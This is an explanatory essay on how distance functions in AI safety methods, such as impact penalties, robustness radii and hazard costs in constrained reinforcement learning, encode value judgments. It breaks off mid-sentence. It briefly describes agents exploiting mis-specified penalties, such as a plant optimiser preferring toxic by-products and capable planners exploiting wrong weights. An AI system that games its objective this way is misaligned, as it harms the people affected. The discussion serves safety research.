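# How distance metrics encode value judgments in AI safety methods

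## What a distance function is and where safety methods use one

A distance function is a rule that takes two things, such as places, images, states of a room or probability distributions, and returns a non-negative number measuring how different they are. AI safety methods, which aim to keep AI systems from causing harm, use distance functions wherever a computer needs a number in place of a word such as "near", "similar" or "small". Someone has to choose which function to use. Suárez-Díaz, García and Herrera (2018) point out in *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* that there are infinitely many distances and that not all of them will suit the data.

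Most of the methods concern one of two kinds of system. The first is the classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes a classifier as a function f that turns a list of d numbers into one of k labels. A colour image is such a list, with three numbers for each pixel, and the label might be "panda" or "stop sign". Developers usually train a classifier by supervised learning, in which they supply many inputs with the correct labels and adjust the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels.

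In reinforcement learning, an agent acts again and again in an environment. The state describes the environment at a given moment, and the policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that, in the words of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), "indicates how well the agent is performing". Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

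V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s stands for states, a for actions and E for the average over all random outcomes. V_π(s₀) is the value of the starting state, the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. For example, the state of a robot that tidies a room might list the temperature and the position of each piece of furniture, while its reward might be one point for every toy in the box, regardless of what happens to the sofa.

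Safety methods use distance functions in several ways. Robot engineers measure how far a machine is from a hazard, such as a person or a cliff edge, and make it brake or turn when it gets too close. Researchers who test classifiers specify which changes to an input count as small, and require the label to stay correct under all of them. Designers of low-impact agents reduce an agent's reward according to how far it has moved the world from some reference state. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often penalise it for drifting from the output probabilities of the model they started with, and Murphy includes this penalty among the standard algorithms. Other researchers compare representations, the vectors of numbers that a trained model uses internally to encode its inputs. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines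 a measure of instability based on the distance between a model's encodings of altered versions of one image.

### Metrics and pseudometrics

A metric is a distance function that obeys three axioms. For all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y (coincidence)
- d(x, y) = d(y, x) (symmetry)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) (the triangle inequality: a detour never shortens the journey)

Non-negativity follows from these properties, because setting z = x in the triangle inequality gives 0 ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, x) = 2d(x, y), where the equality holds by symmetry.

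Many useful distance functions break an axiom. Cycling time between the top and bottom of a hill is not symmetric, because riding up takes longer than riding down. Squared distance breaks the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Programmers still use squared distance because it saves computing a square root and, as Suárez-Díaz and colleagues note, it ranks pairs from nearest to farthest in the same order as ordinary distance.

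A pseudometric relaxes the coincidence requirement, so two different things can be at distance zero whenever the rule leaves out a feature that distinguishes them. If a robot's state records where a vase stands but not whether it is cracked, a room with a cracked vase is at distance zero from the same room with the vase intact. The kind of pseudometric that Suárez-Díaz and colleagues study amounts to a proper metric on a space with fewer dimensions. They treat this mostly as a convenience because it makes data easier to handle, but a safety engineer has more reason to worry about which dimensions are left out.

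### Norms, norm balls and weights

When the things to compare are lists of numbers, the usual distances come from norms. A norm measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and it obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between x and y is then the norm of the difference v = x − y, written ‖x − y‖. Four measures recur in the safety literature, and they can disagree about which of two changes is bigger:

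| Measure | Formula | Size of (3, 4) | Size of (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many of the vᵢ are not zero | 2 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values of the vᵢ | 7 | 6 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²) | 5 | 6 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value among the vᵢ | 4 | 6 |

By ℓ0 and ℓ1 the change (3, 4) is the larger one. By ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it is the smaller. (Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling a vector leaves the count of its non-zero entries where it was, but the name has stuck.)

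A norm ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance ε of a given point. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. These norms are mathematically equivalent in the sense that a sequence converging to a point under one converges to it under all of them, but they are not interchangeable in a method that uses a fixed radius. The corner of an ℓ∞ ball is √n times ε from the centre in straight-line distance, where n is the number of coordinates. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore includes both the norm and the radius in the specification of a robust classifier, while acknowledging that the norms it discusses are imperfect models of human perception.

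All four measures treat every coordinate alike. Weighted Euclidean distance does not:

d(x, y) = √(w₁v₁² + w₂v₂² + … + wₙvₙ²)

Each weight wᵢ is a non-negative number, and a weight of zero deletes a feature and leaves a pseudometric. The general form is the Mahalanobis distance √(vᵀMv), in which M is a square table of weights, restricted so that the quantity under the root never goes negative. Entries on the diagonal of M are the ordinary weights, and entries off it let features count in combination. Suárez-Díaz and colleagues show that M always factors as LᵀL, which gives

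d_M(x, y) = ‖L(x − y)‖₂

The weighted distance is the Euclidean distance after applying the linear map L to the data. When M is diagonal, L only stretches or shrinks each axis, so giving a feature more weight is the same as recording it in a smaller unit.

### Divergences

Probability distributions need another tool. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a divergence measures how one such distribution differs from another. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

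D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) measures the average extra surprise from expecting Q when outcomes follow P. Suppose P gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, while Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then D(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and D(Q‖P) is about 0.37. The order matters because the formula weights each disagreement by the outcome's probability under the first distribution, so an outcome that is very rare under P adds almost nothing to D(P‖Q), however common it is under Q. KL divergence is a distance function but not a metric, because it isn't symmetric and doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

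### Four choices behind any safety use

Whoever builds a method around a distance formula also has to choose which features to record, how to weight and combine them, what reference point to measure from, and where to set the threshold, which is the distance at which the method starts to treat a difference as too large or a hazard as too near.

Low-impact agents show the parts clearly. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the reward of such an agent as

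R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where R_spec is the reward for the task, b is a baseline state, d is the distance of the actual state from the baseline, and λ is the price of each unit of distance. They discuss the baseline, the distance and the price as separate design decisions, each with its own ways of going wrong.

Their example of a chemical plant shows why the choice of features matters. An AI system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Some by-products, such as oxygen, are harmless, and others are toxic. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the system does better with a reaction that yields a little poison than with one that yields more oxygen. Adjusting λ does not help, because a high value shuts the plant and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The case is hypothetical, but it has the same fault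 as the cracked vase example, since the distance between a kilogram of oxygen and a kilogram of poison is zero. The philosopher Nelson Goodman complained more generally that similarity means little until someone says in what respect things are similar.

Weighting and combination include the choice of norm and the weights inside it. In the formula for low-impact agents, they also include λ. Lindner and colleagues observe that λ generally has to convert the units of the distance into the units of the reward.

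Safety methods measure distance from different reference points. A test of a classifier measures it from the original image, and a hazard margin measures it from the edge of the hazard. For low-impact agents, the usual reference is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. That baseline suits a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that for an agent driving on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash, so staying close to the baseline doesn't show that the agent is safe.

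Thresholds often get the least explanation. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers who attack image classifiers with small perturbations often choose the size ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at the resulting pictures. The paper instead picks, for each model, dataset and norm, the ε at which accuracy falls to a third of its normal level. This makes norms comparable, as intended, but it ties the threshold to how often the model fails rather than to what a viewer would notice. Where a method has no explicit threshold, a penalty weight λ on distance can play a similar role. Lindner and colleagues explain that λ can be read as the weight at which an agent penalized for distance would settle on the same behaviour as an agent under a fixed limit.

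### The same two outcomes in metres and kilometres

Suppose the tidying robot can finish its job in two ways. Outcome P moves the furniture 3 m and warms the room by 0.1 °C. Outcome Q moves the furniture 0.5 m and warms the room by 2 °C. The designer wants the outcome closer to "no change" and measures closeness by plain Euclidean distance.

If furniture is measured in metres, P is at distance √(3² + 0.1²) = 3.00 and Q is at √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, so Q is nearer. If we change only that unit to kilometres and leave the room as it is, P is at √(0.003² + 0.1²) = 0.10 and Q is at √(0.0005² + 2²) = 2.00, so P is nearer by a factor of twenty.

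The choice of unit set an exchange rate between movement and warming. Suppose one metre of movement counts for as much as c degrees of warming. The two outcomes tie when (3c)² + 0.1² = (0.5c)² + 2², which gives c ≈ 0.68. Someone should rank Q nearer if a metre matters more to them than about two thirds of a degree, and P nearer if it matters less. Calculating in metres set c at 1 and calculating in kilometres set it at 0.001, but neither value was based on anyone's judgment of how much moving the sofa matters compared with warming.

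Using a different norm does not solve the problem. The rankings under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ also reverse between metres and kilometres. ℓ0 does not depend on units, but it ranks the two outcomes equally because each changes two features.

Statisticians often remove units by dividing each feature by its usual spread. In a house where furniture typically shifts by 1 m and the temperature by 0.5 °C, P's distance is then 3.01 and Q's is 4.03. In a draughty house where the temperature typically shifts by 5 °C, P's distance is 3.00 and Q's is 0.64. Switching from metres to kilometres no longer changes the distances, but the ranking of P and Q depends on which house the data came from.

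### What "value-laden" means

A concept is value-laden if nobody can apply it correctly without knowing what people care about. The Alignment Forum's entry *value laden* gives the example of a cancer cure that should have no important side effects. A 5% rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone probably matters little, but a 5% rise in serotonin that markedly changes the patient's mood matters a lot. A distance function based on percentage changes in blood chemistry would treat the two changes as equal in size. According to the entry, a system could predict every biological consequence of the drug and still be unable to tell which change is important, because importance depends on human priorities as well as on biology.

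Thresholds can also depend on value judgments. The entry uses the example of a computer simulation of a person's brain. Brains are almost certainly chaotic, so no simulation will match the original exactly, and a simulation is "good enough" only if the remaining differences take away almost nothing that anyone values.

Someone who calls a distance function value-laden may be making any of three claims, and they need separate evidence.

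Saying that a distance encodes a value judgment may mean that the distance has consequences people care about. The robot that measures in metres leaves the room warm, while the one that measures in kilometres leaves the sofa out of place, and the residents will probably mind one more than the other. The unit would have these consequences even if the engineer had picked it at random.

A stronger claim is that choosing the distance requires a value judgment, because measuring the room can't determine how many degrees should count as much as one metre. That requires a view about what matters to the room's occupants.

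Another complaint is that the value judgment goes unstated. An engineer who keeps the default units makes a judgment without writing it down, and may not notice making it. A stated judgment would be, for example, "one metre counts as 5 °C, because the occupant is blind and finds the way by the furniture."

In *On "Value-Laden" Science*, the philosopher of science Zina Ward (2021) separates four relations between values and a choice in research: values can motivate the choice, justify it, cause it or be affected by it. The coin-tossing engineer's choice affects values, though no value motivated it. Ward's handbook chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, gives an example of a value causing a choice without motivating the person who makes it. Keira, who wants to save money, lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest of the ten. Frugality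 shaped the result but didn't motivate Randall. Similarly, when an engineer inherits a radius or a unit from someone else's code, that person's values can shape the result without motivating the engineer.

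## Can similarity be judged without values?

In the tidying robot's distance, the exchange rate between a metre and a degree came from a choice of units. A designer might hope to get it from somewhere better, such as the physics of the room or the way people perceive it. There is a general argument that no such source is enough for a safety method. It has three premises:

1. Anyone who judges how similar two things are overall must select respects of comparison and weight them.
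2. A safety method needs a distance whose weights track what matters.
3. What matters depends on what people value.

If all three claims are true, nobody can pick the right distance for a safety method without knowing what people value, so the distance is value-laden. The argument doesn't cover every distance. An astronomer can measure how far away a star is without knowing what anyone values, because the question already specifies the one respect in which to compare things.

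### Counting shared properties

A designer cannot avoid weighting properties by counting how many two things share, because every pair shares the same number. Goodman shows this in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He treats a property as the class of things that have it, so in a universe of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

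The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved much the same result and called it the ugly duckling theorem, because an ugly duckling turns out to share as many properties with a swan as two swans share with each other. Suppose a pond holds a white male swan, a white female swan and a grey female duckling. Three birds form eight classes:

| Property | Male swan | Female swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | yes | yes | no |
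| female | no | yes | yes |
| grey or male | yes | no | yes |
| male | yes | no | no |
| white and female | no | yes | no |
| grey | no | no | yes |
| white or grey | yes | yes | yes |
| white and grey | no | no | no |

Every pair of birds shares two properties. All three birds share "white or grey". The two swans also share "white", the male swan and the duckling share "grey or male", and the female swan and the duckling share "female".

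A language could have a single word, say "grale", for "grey or male". For these three birds, its speakers would have to express "male" by the compound "white and grale", so the fact that English needs a compound for "grey or male" doesn't show that it isn't a real property. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the duckling puzzle with Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. He calls the common source of both puzzles "logico-linguistic".

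Breaking the tie means counting some properties more than others. Goodman considers weighting them by importance, but objects that importance shifts with context and interests. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the owner by destination. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The colourless two look most alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red glass holds water with vegetable dye. For someone who is thirsty, the clear water is much more like the red water than like the acid.

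Weights can also come from sources other than human interests. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes weighting each class of things by the length of a computer program that generates it, with shorter programs counting for more. This breaks Watanabe's tie without relying on anyone's values. The weights depend somewhat on the programming language, but a mathematician could choose one by convention.

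So the need for weights does not by itself bring in values. But program length is a problematic basis for safety because a simple property is not necessarily important. A program that sorts Goodman's glasses by colour is probably much shorter than one that sorts them by whether drinking their contents would injure someone's throat.

### How people judge similarity

Human judgment is another possible source of weights. The psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's similarity judgments behave like a metric and found that they often do not. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each object as a set of features and proposes the contrast model:

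S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

S(a, b) is the similarity of a to b. A ∩ B is the set of features that the objects share, A − B the features that only a has, and B − A the features that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. When asked how similar a is to b, people tend to focus on a, so α is usually larger than β.

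The model therefore allows similarity to be greater in one direction than the other. Suppose two countries share three equally prominent features, and the lesser-known country has one feature of its own while the better-known country has four. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the lesser-known country to the better-known one is 3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1. In the other direction it is 3 − 2 − 0.1 = 0.9.

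Tversky found that 66 of 69 Israeli students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. This preference might reflect only a habit of speech, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. Average similarity ratings were significantly higher when the more prominent country came second.

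Context had a larger effect. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most like Austria:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% (Poland) |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% (Norway) |

Replacing Poland with Norway reversed the order in which people ranked Sweden and Hungary by similarity to Austria. Tversky suggests that people group the options before comparing them and give more weight to the features that distinguish a group. People pair Hungary with Poland as Eastern European when Poland is on the list, which leaves Austria with Sweden, but when Norway takes Poland's place they pair Sweden with Norway as Scandinavian, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

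People may pick the same pair as the more similar or the more different one, depending on which question they are asked. When students compared West and East Germany with Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of one group picked the Germanys as the more similar pair, and 70% of another group picked them as the more different pair. The Germanys had many well-known features in common and many that set them apart, and people seem to give common features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

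These results support the premise that people select and weight the respects in which they compare things. They don't show that values set the weights, because nobody's values changed when Norway replaced Poland in the list of options. They also mean that if a designer tries to copy human similarity judgments, the wording of the question and the options offered will affect the copy.

The weights are not arbitrary, though. In another of Tversky's studies, 48 people rated the similarity of every pair among twelve vehicles, and 40 others listed the vehicles' features. Counting common and distinctive features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72. Weighting features by how many people listed them raised this to 0.87, and estimating the weights from the similarity ratings raised it to 0.94.

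Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that the process of comparing things systematically determines the respects in which they are judged similar. They cite an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much less similar when given no context than when thinking about pets. They also describe studies in which an adult pointed to an object and asked young children to find another like it. When the adult called the object by a made-up noun such as "wug", the children relied more on shape and less on size or texture.

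Defenders of similarity have built this dependence on context into their theories by replacing the single scale of similarity with a family of scales, one for each context. In the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's version, people have separate spaces for colour, sound, shape and so on, and a context selects some of these spaces and stretches their axes. Similarity is precise once the context is fixed. This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is too vague to be useful, but it means that something has to select and weight the respects in which things are compared. In conversation, shared context usually does this. A robot that fetches drinks has only the context its designers gave it or trained it to recognise, so someone has to make sure it compares liquids as a thirsty person would.

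### Combining rankings

A designer may know which of two outcomes is closer to the baseline in each respect, but not by how much. Even then, if one outcome moves the furniture less and also warms the room less, it is closer overall whatever the weights are. The philosopher Michael Morreau, who calls this dominance, accepts such comparisons in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) but points out that they leave most pairs unranked.

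Counting the respects in which each candidate does better would close the gaps, but it can produce a cycle. In Morreau's example, Alfie, Bozo and Coco compete to be the person most like you:

| Respect | Most like you | Second | Least like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alfie | Bozo | Coco |
| Second | Bozo | Coco | Alfie |
| Third | Coco | Alfie | Bozo |

Suppose Alfie is more like you than Bozo is in two respects out of three, Bozo is more like you than Coco is in two out of three, and Coco is more like you than Alfie is in two out of three. Then no candidate is the closest to you. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with respects of similarity in place of voters.

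The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, restate his conditions for similarity. A method for turning rankings in several respects into one overall ranking should satisfy all of these:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method can handle every possible combination of rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if x is closer than y in every respect, x is closer overall.
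- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of x and y depends only on how the respects rank x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single respect always overrides the others.

Arrow's theorem is that when there are at least three things to rank, no method satisfies all four requirements and always produces a ranking without cycles. Morreau proves a slightly more general version, in which a method that meets the other requirements must have a dictator. Kroedel and Huber use noses as an example of a dictator. If someone's nose were more like Caesar's than Pompey's nose was, that person would be more like Caesar overall than Pompey was, regardless of their other features.

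Safety engineers may object less than philosophers do to a "dictator", a respect of similarity that always overrides the others, because they might want injury to people to override damage to furniture. But a robot that gave injury strict priority would flood the house to avoid even the smallest increase in the chance of a bruised toe. Choosing which respect comes first is also a value judgment.

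Dropping independence is another way out. Morreau's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. It never produces a cycle, but moving a third option up or down can reverse the order of the other two. Tversky's students showed a similar reversal when Norway replaced Poland, though the swap made neither Sweden nor Hungary any more like Austria. This could be dangerous in a safety method, because the ranking of two outcomes might depend on which other outcomes the designer happened to list.

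A designer could also ask for grades instead of rankings. If a panel grades the change in each respect as "slight", "moderate" or "severe", ranking outcomes by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions in a form adapted to grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this works only if the graders share a common language of grades. Here the respects take the place of the graders, so a "severe" movement of furniture has to be comparable with a "severe" rise in temperature, and someone must decide how much of each counts as "severe".

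### Adding up measured differences

Kroedel and Huber escape Arrow's theorem by using numbers. They give each possibility a rank in each respect, where 0 means closest to the actual world and larger numbers mean farther away. The overall rank is a weighted sum:

r(w) = m₁r₁(w) + m₂r₂(w) + … + mₙrₙ(w) − MIN

Here w is a possibility, the m's are weights, and subtracting MIN makes the lowest overall rank 0. This weighted sum satisfies numerical versions of Arrow's conditions without requiring that any single respect of similarity determine the overall ranking.

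Their example shows where the weights come from. A university department hires Alice, who has one book and forty articles. Brenda has forty articles and no book, while Charlotte has one book and no articles. If Alice had declined, the department would have hired Brenda. In a second scenario, Alice still has her book, but she and Brenda have only two articles each, and the department would have hired Charlotte instead. If an article counts as 1 and a book as m, Brenda is at distance m from Alice in both scenarios, while Charlotte is at distance 40 in the first and 2 in the second. With any whole number from 3 to 39 for m, the candidate closer to Alice is the one the department would have hired in each scenario.

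The sum works, but that range for m comes from the department's hiring preferences, not from anything about books and articles themselves. Kroedel and Huber also consider a department that requires only one publication of any kind. Adding up the figures can't produce the verdict in either scenario, so they introduce a new respect of comparison, whether a candidate has published at all. The department's priorities therefore determine which respects are compared as well as their weights.

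Morreau argues that numerical scores alone do not avoid Arrow's problem. Suppose similarity in each respect is measured on a scale like Celsius, where the unit and the zero are conventional. When a designer compares just two outcomes in one respect, changing the unit and the zero can turn their scores into any other pair in the same order. Only the order is meaningful, so the problem remains. The economist Amartya Sen similarly found that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough unless those strengths can be compared between people. Kroedel and Huber's sum needs the same comparability between respects, which their weights provide.

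Distances have one advantage over Morreau's similarities, which is a natural zero at "no change". This lets the designer multiply the differences instead of adding them, so that units no longer affect the ranking. For the tidying robot, outcome P (3 m and 0.1 °C) scores 0.3 and outcome Q (0.5 m and 2 °C) scores 1.0, so P counts as the smaller change, and it still does if the furniture's movement is measured in kilometres. But an outcome that leaves the furniture exactly in place then scores zero, however much the temperature changes. The designer also still has to choose weights, now as exponents. Squaring the furniture term gives P 0.9 and Q 0.5, which makes Q the smaller change.

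Morreau also doubts weighted sums because there may be no correct exchange rate between respects of similarity. If someone who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to your temperature must that person become to be as similar to you as before? Morreau finds it hard to believe that this question has even a rough answer. Kroedel and Huber think it has a vague one. If Jones is heavier and much hotter than you and gains one kilogram, it seems natural to say that Jones need cool "only a little" to make up for it. If Jones gains a hundred kilograms, Jones would have to cool "vastly". Some trades are also more clearly inadequate than others, which is typical of vague words such as "bald" and would be odd if weight and temperature could not be compared at all.

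Kroedel and Huber seem to have the stronger argument here, but their answer still permits a wide range of rates, and a designer's program needs one number. Morreau allows that people can sometimes make up a rate to suit themselves. For example, car enthusiasts might decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as "Little Bastard", the car that James Dean crashed. Morreau objects to such stipulation as a basis for metaphysics, where the facts should not depend on anyone's decision. This objection doesn't apply to engineers, because stipulating weights is part of their job. Their weights should be judged by whether they are good for the people affected.

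### Do the weights have to track what matters?

A designer who sets a separate limit for each respect, such as 1 m for furniture movement and 0.5 °C for warming, and rules out any outcome that exceeds either is still choosing weights. The rule accepts an outcome when the larger of (movement ÷ 1 m) and (warming ÷ 0.5 °C) is at most 1. This is a weighted ℓ∞ ball in which each weight is the reciprocal of a limit. Very tight limits on everything would make the choice of weights less important, but they would also stop the robot from tidying.

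The premise is also too strong because a wrong weight does no harm if no available choice depends on it. The tidying robot's ranking of outcomes P and Q by Euclidean distance depends only on whether a metre counts for more than about two thirds of a degree, and the hiring department's distance works with any m from 3 to 39. Rough weights can be enough for a machine with a few familiar options. A more capable machine that searches through many unusual plans is more likely to find one that exploits an error in the weights or a respect that the designer left out.

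Some AI alignment researchers have noticed that hard problems about AI often seem to reduce to finding the right distance function. They suspect that this reduction usually makes no progress. If the distance has to reflect human values, defining it is as hard as getting an AI system to act on those values. For image classifiers, there is a proof that a distance matching human judgment is as hard to build as the classifier itself.

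One promising way to measure distance between mathematical proofs fails to capture whether they are similar. Suppose two proofs count as using the same idea if small edits can turn one into the other while every intermediate version remains a valid proof. A long proof can then be turned into a completely different one-line proof of the same theorem by adding the one-line proof at the end and deleting the long proof bit by bit. Each edit is small, and every intermediate version is valid because it contains the one-line proof, so the two proofs count as using the same idea. The example doesn't involve moral values, but whether two proofs share an idea depends on which differences mathematicians find important.

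Critics of this pessimism point out that face recognition systems perform well using a learned distance between photographs. This is a fair objection to the claim that all useful distances are hard to get, and the difficulty may lie only in writing them by hand. But the training data for face recognition include labels for which photographs show the same person, and identity is all the distance has to track. Tversky's vehicle weights also came from people's ratings. Learning moves the value judgment into the choice of examples and labels, where it may be much easier to make than in a formula. A designer still needs a fully specified distance to prove something about a system's behaviour under every small change.

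Another reply is that nobody needs one best distance. A pilot measures the distance between two towns in a straight line, while a driver measures it in travel time. Using different distances for different tasks makes each one easier to choose, because the task rules out many of the respects in which things could be compared. But the argument about values still applies within each task. A designer can know exactly what a low-impact robot is for without knowing how the residents would weigh warmth against a displaced sofa.

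### Could people with different values share a distance?

A group of AI systems that each had a different goal could never agree on a common one, but almost all of them might accept a common metric for their reasoning, because each would lose very little by using it. If the metric were biased against a system's interests, that system could correct for the bias. This suggests that a metric depends less on values than a goal does.

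One answer is that "almost all" goals makes sense only if someone has decided how to weight the possible goals, which is already something like a value judgment. A more practical difficulty is that a system can correct for a biased metric only if it measures first and applies its own goal afterwards. Two residents who disagree about the sofa can both accept a report that the robot moved it 3 m and warmed the room by 0.1 °C, and then each judge how bad that is, but they can't both accept a single number that combines the two changes. The low-impact reward that Lindner and colleagues describe uses the distance directly as a single number, and no later step corrects it.

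What matters depends on values, but not every choice of distance is controversial. A designer whose metric puts hydrochloric acid far from water relies on chemistry and medicine for what the acid does to a throat, and on the value judgment that this is bad, which hardly anyone would dispute. Value judgments about furniture and room temperature are more likely to divide people, as are those in many of the cases where human judges disagree about what is similar.

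### Thresholds and the cost of error

Even a distance metric that compares things in only one respect needs a threshold for what counts as similar. Philosophers of science discuss a closely related problem called inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought that people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

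The same reasoning applies to a robot that fetches drinks. Let p be the probability that a glass contains water, A the cost of serving acid and W the cost of withholding water. Serving the glass has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)A < pW, or

p > A / (A + W)

If serving acid is a thousand times as bad as withholding water, the robot should serve the glass only when the probability that it holds water is above 99.9%. If the liquid is for rinsing a paintbrush and the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough. Suppose the robot's sensor measures how far a liquid is from pure water, and tests show that 99.9% of samples at distance 0.02 are water but only half of those at distance 0.3 are. The distance threshold should then be 0.02 for a drink and 0.3 for rinsing a paintbrush, although the sensor and the distance function are the same.

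The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This is possible for a monitoring tool that shows its reading to a person, but not for a robot that must either pour or not pour. Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct.

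Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make long before they draw a conclusion. In one of her examples, from studies of the toxic pollutant dioxin, pathologists disagreed about whether the same slides of rat liver showed cancer. Counting a borderline slide as cancer risks needless regulation, and counting it as healthy risks exposing people to a dangerous chemical. The tests that link the robot's distances to probabilities also require someone to decide whether slightly contaminated samples count as water.

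A perfect sensor would remove uncertainty about what is in a glass, but not the need for a threshold. If a robot's sensor measures one part of acid in ten thousand, someone still has to decide whether the liquid is close enough to water to drink.

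## How hazard margins define near

A robot that keeps away from people and a car that keeps its distance from the car in front both need a definition of "near". The relevant features are mostly positions and speeds, which engineers can measure. But engineers still have to decide how close is too close, whether some hazards matter more than others, and whether the machine may ever come closer than the limit.

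### A budget for unsafe behaviour

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives two numbers after each action, a reward r for progress on its task and a cost c for unsafe behaviour. Developers look for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget d:

maximise E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ] subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

The alternative is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer can't know beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer states how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable and an algorithm finds the penalty. Lagrangian methods, for example,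 increase the penalty during training while the agent is over budget and reduce it while the agent is under.

A limit is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but someone still has to choose it. Ray and colleagues describe the limit, d, as a "human-selected hyperparameter", meaning that people set it and training does not change it.

They tested the approach in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019. Robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default, each time step counts as 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 on the total.

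Averaged over 18 environments, robots trained to stay within the budget with a standard Lagrangian method earned 24% as much reward as robots trained with the same algorithm and no constraint. They almost kept to the budget, with an average overshoot 2.6% as large as the unconstrained robots'.

### Shallow and deep intrusions

A hazard in these environments is usually a disc, and a robot is "in" it when the robot's distance from the disc's centre is no more than the disc's radius. The software library OmniSafe (2023) uses a radius of 0.2 m and measures from the robot's centre. A robot whose centre is 0.21 m from the disc's centre therefore incurs no cost, even if its side overlaps the disc. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by requiring the two centres to be at least the sum of the robot's and the hazard's radii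 apart.

The designer also has to decide whether the cost should depend on how deep into the hazard the agent goes. Safety Gym's default cost does not. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also assigns a cost for entering a hazard, but its *Geom* documentation page gives a formula in which the cost grows with depth, c × (radius − distance). OmniSafe's code for the same environments assigns a cost of 1 for any entry by default and offers a depth-based cost as an option.

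*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark for the same kind of research, often uses depth-based costs. In its navigation tasks, the cost for a round hazard of radius r that the robot can pass through is proportional to max(0, 1 − distance/r). A walking task squares this quantity, so that grazing the edge of a hazard incurs a lower cost than landing in the middle. Another task simulates a low ceiling with a hinge cost, which is zero up to a height limit and rises steadily above it.

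The choice of formula determines how many shallow intrusions are as bad as one deep one. If each formula charges 1 at the hazard's centre, a budget of 25 allows the following numbers of steps:

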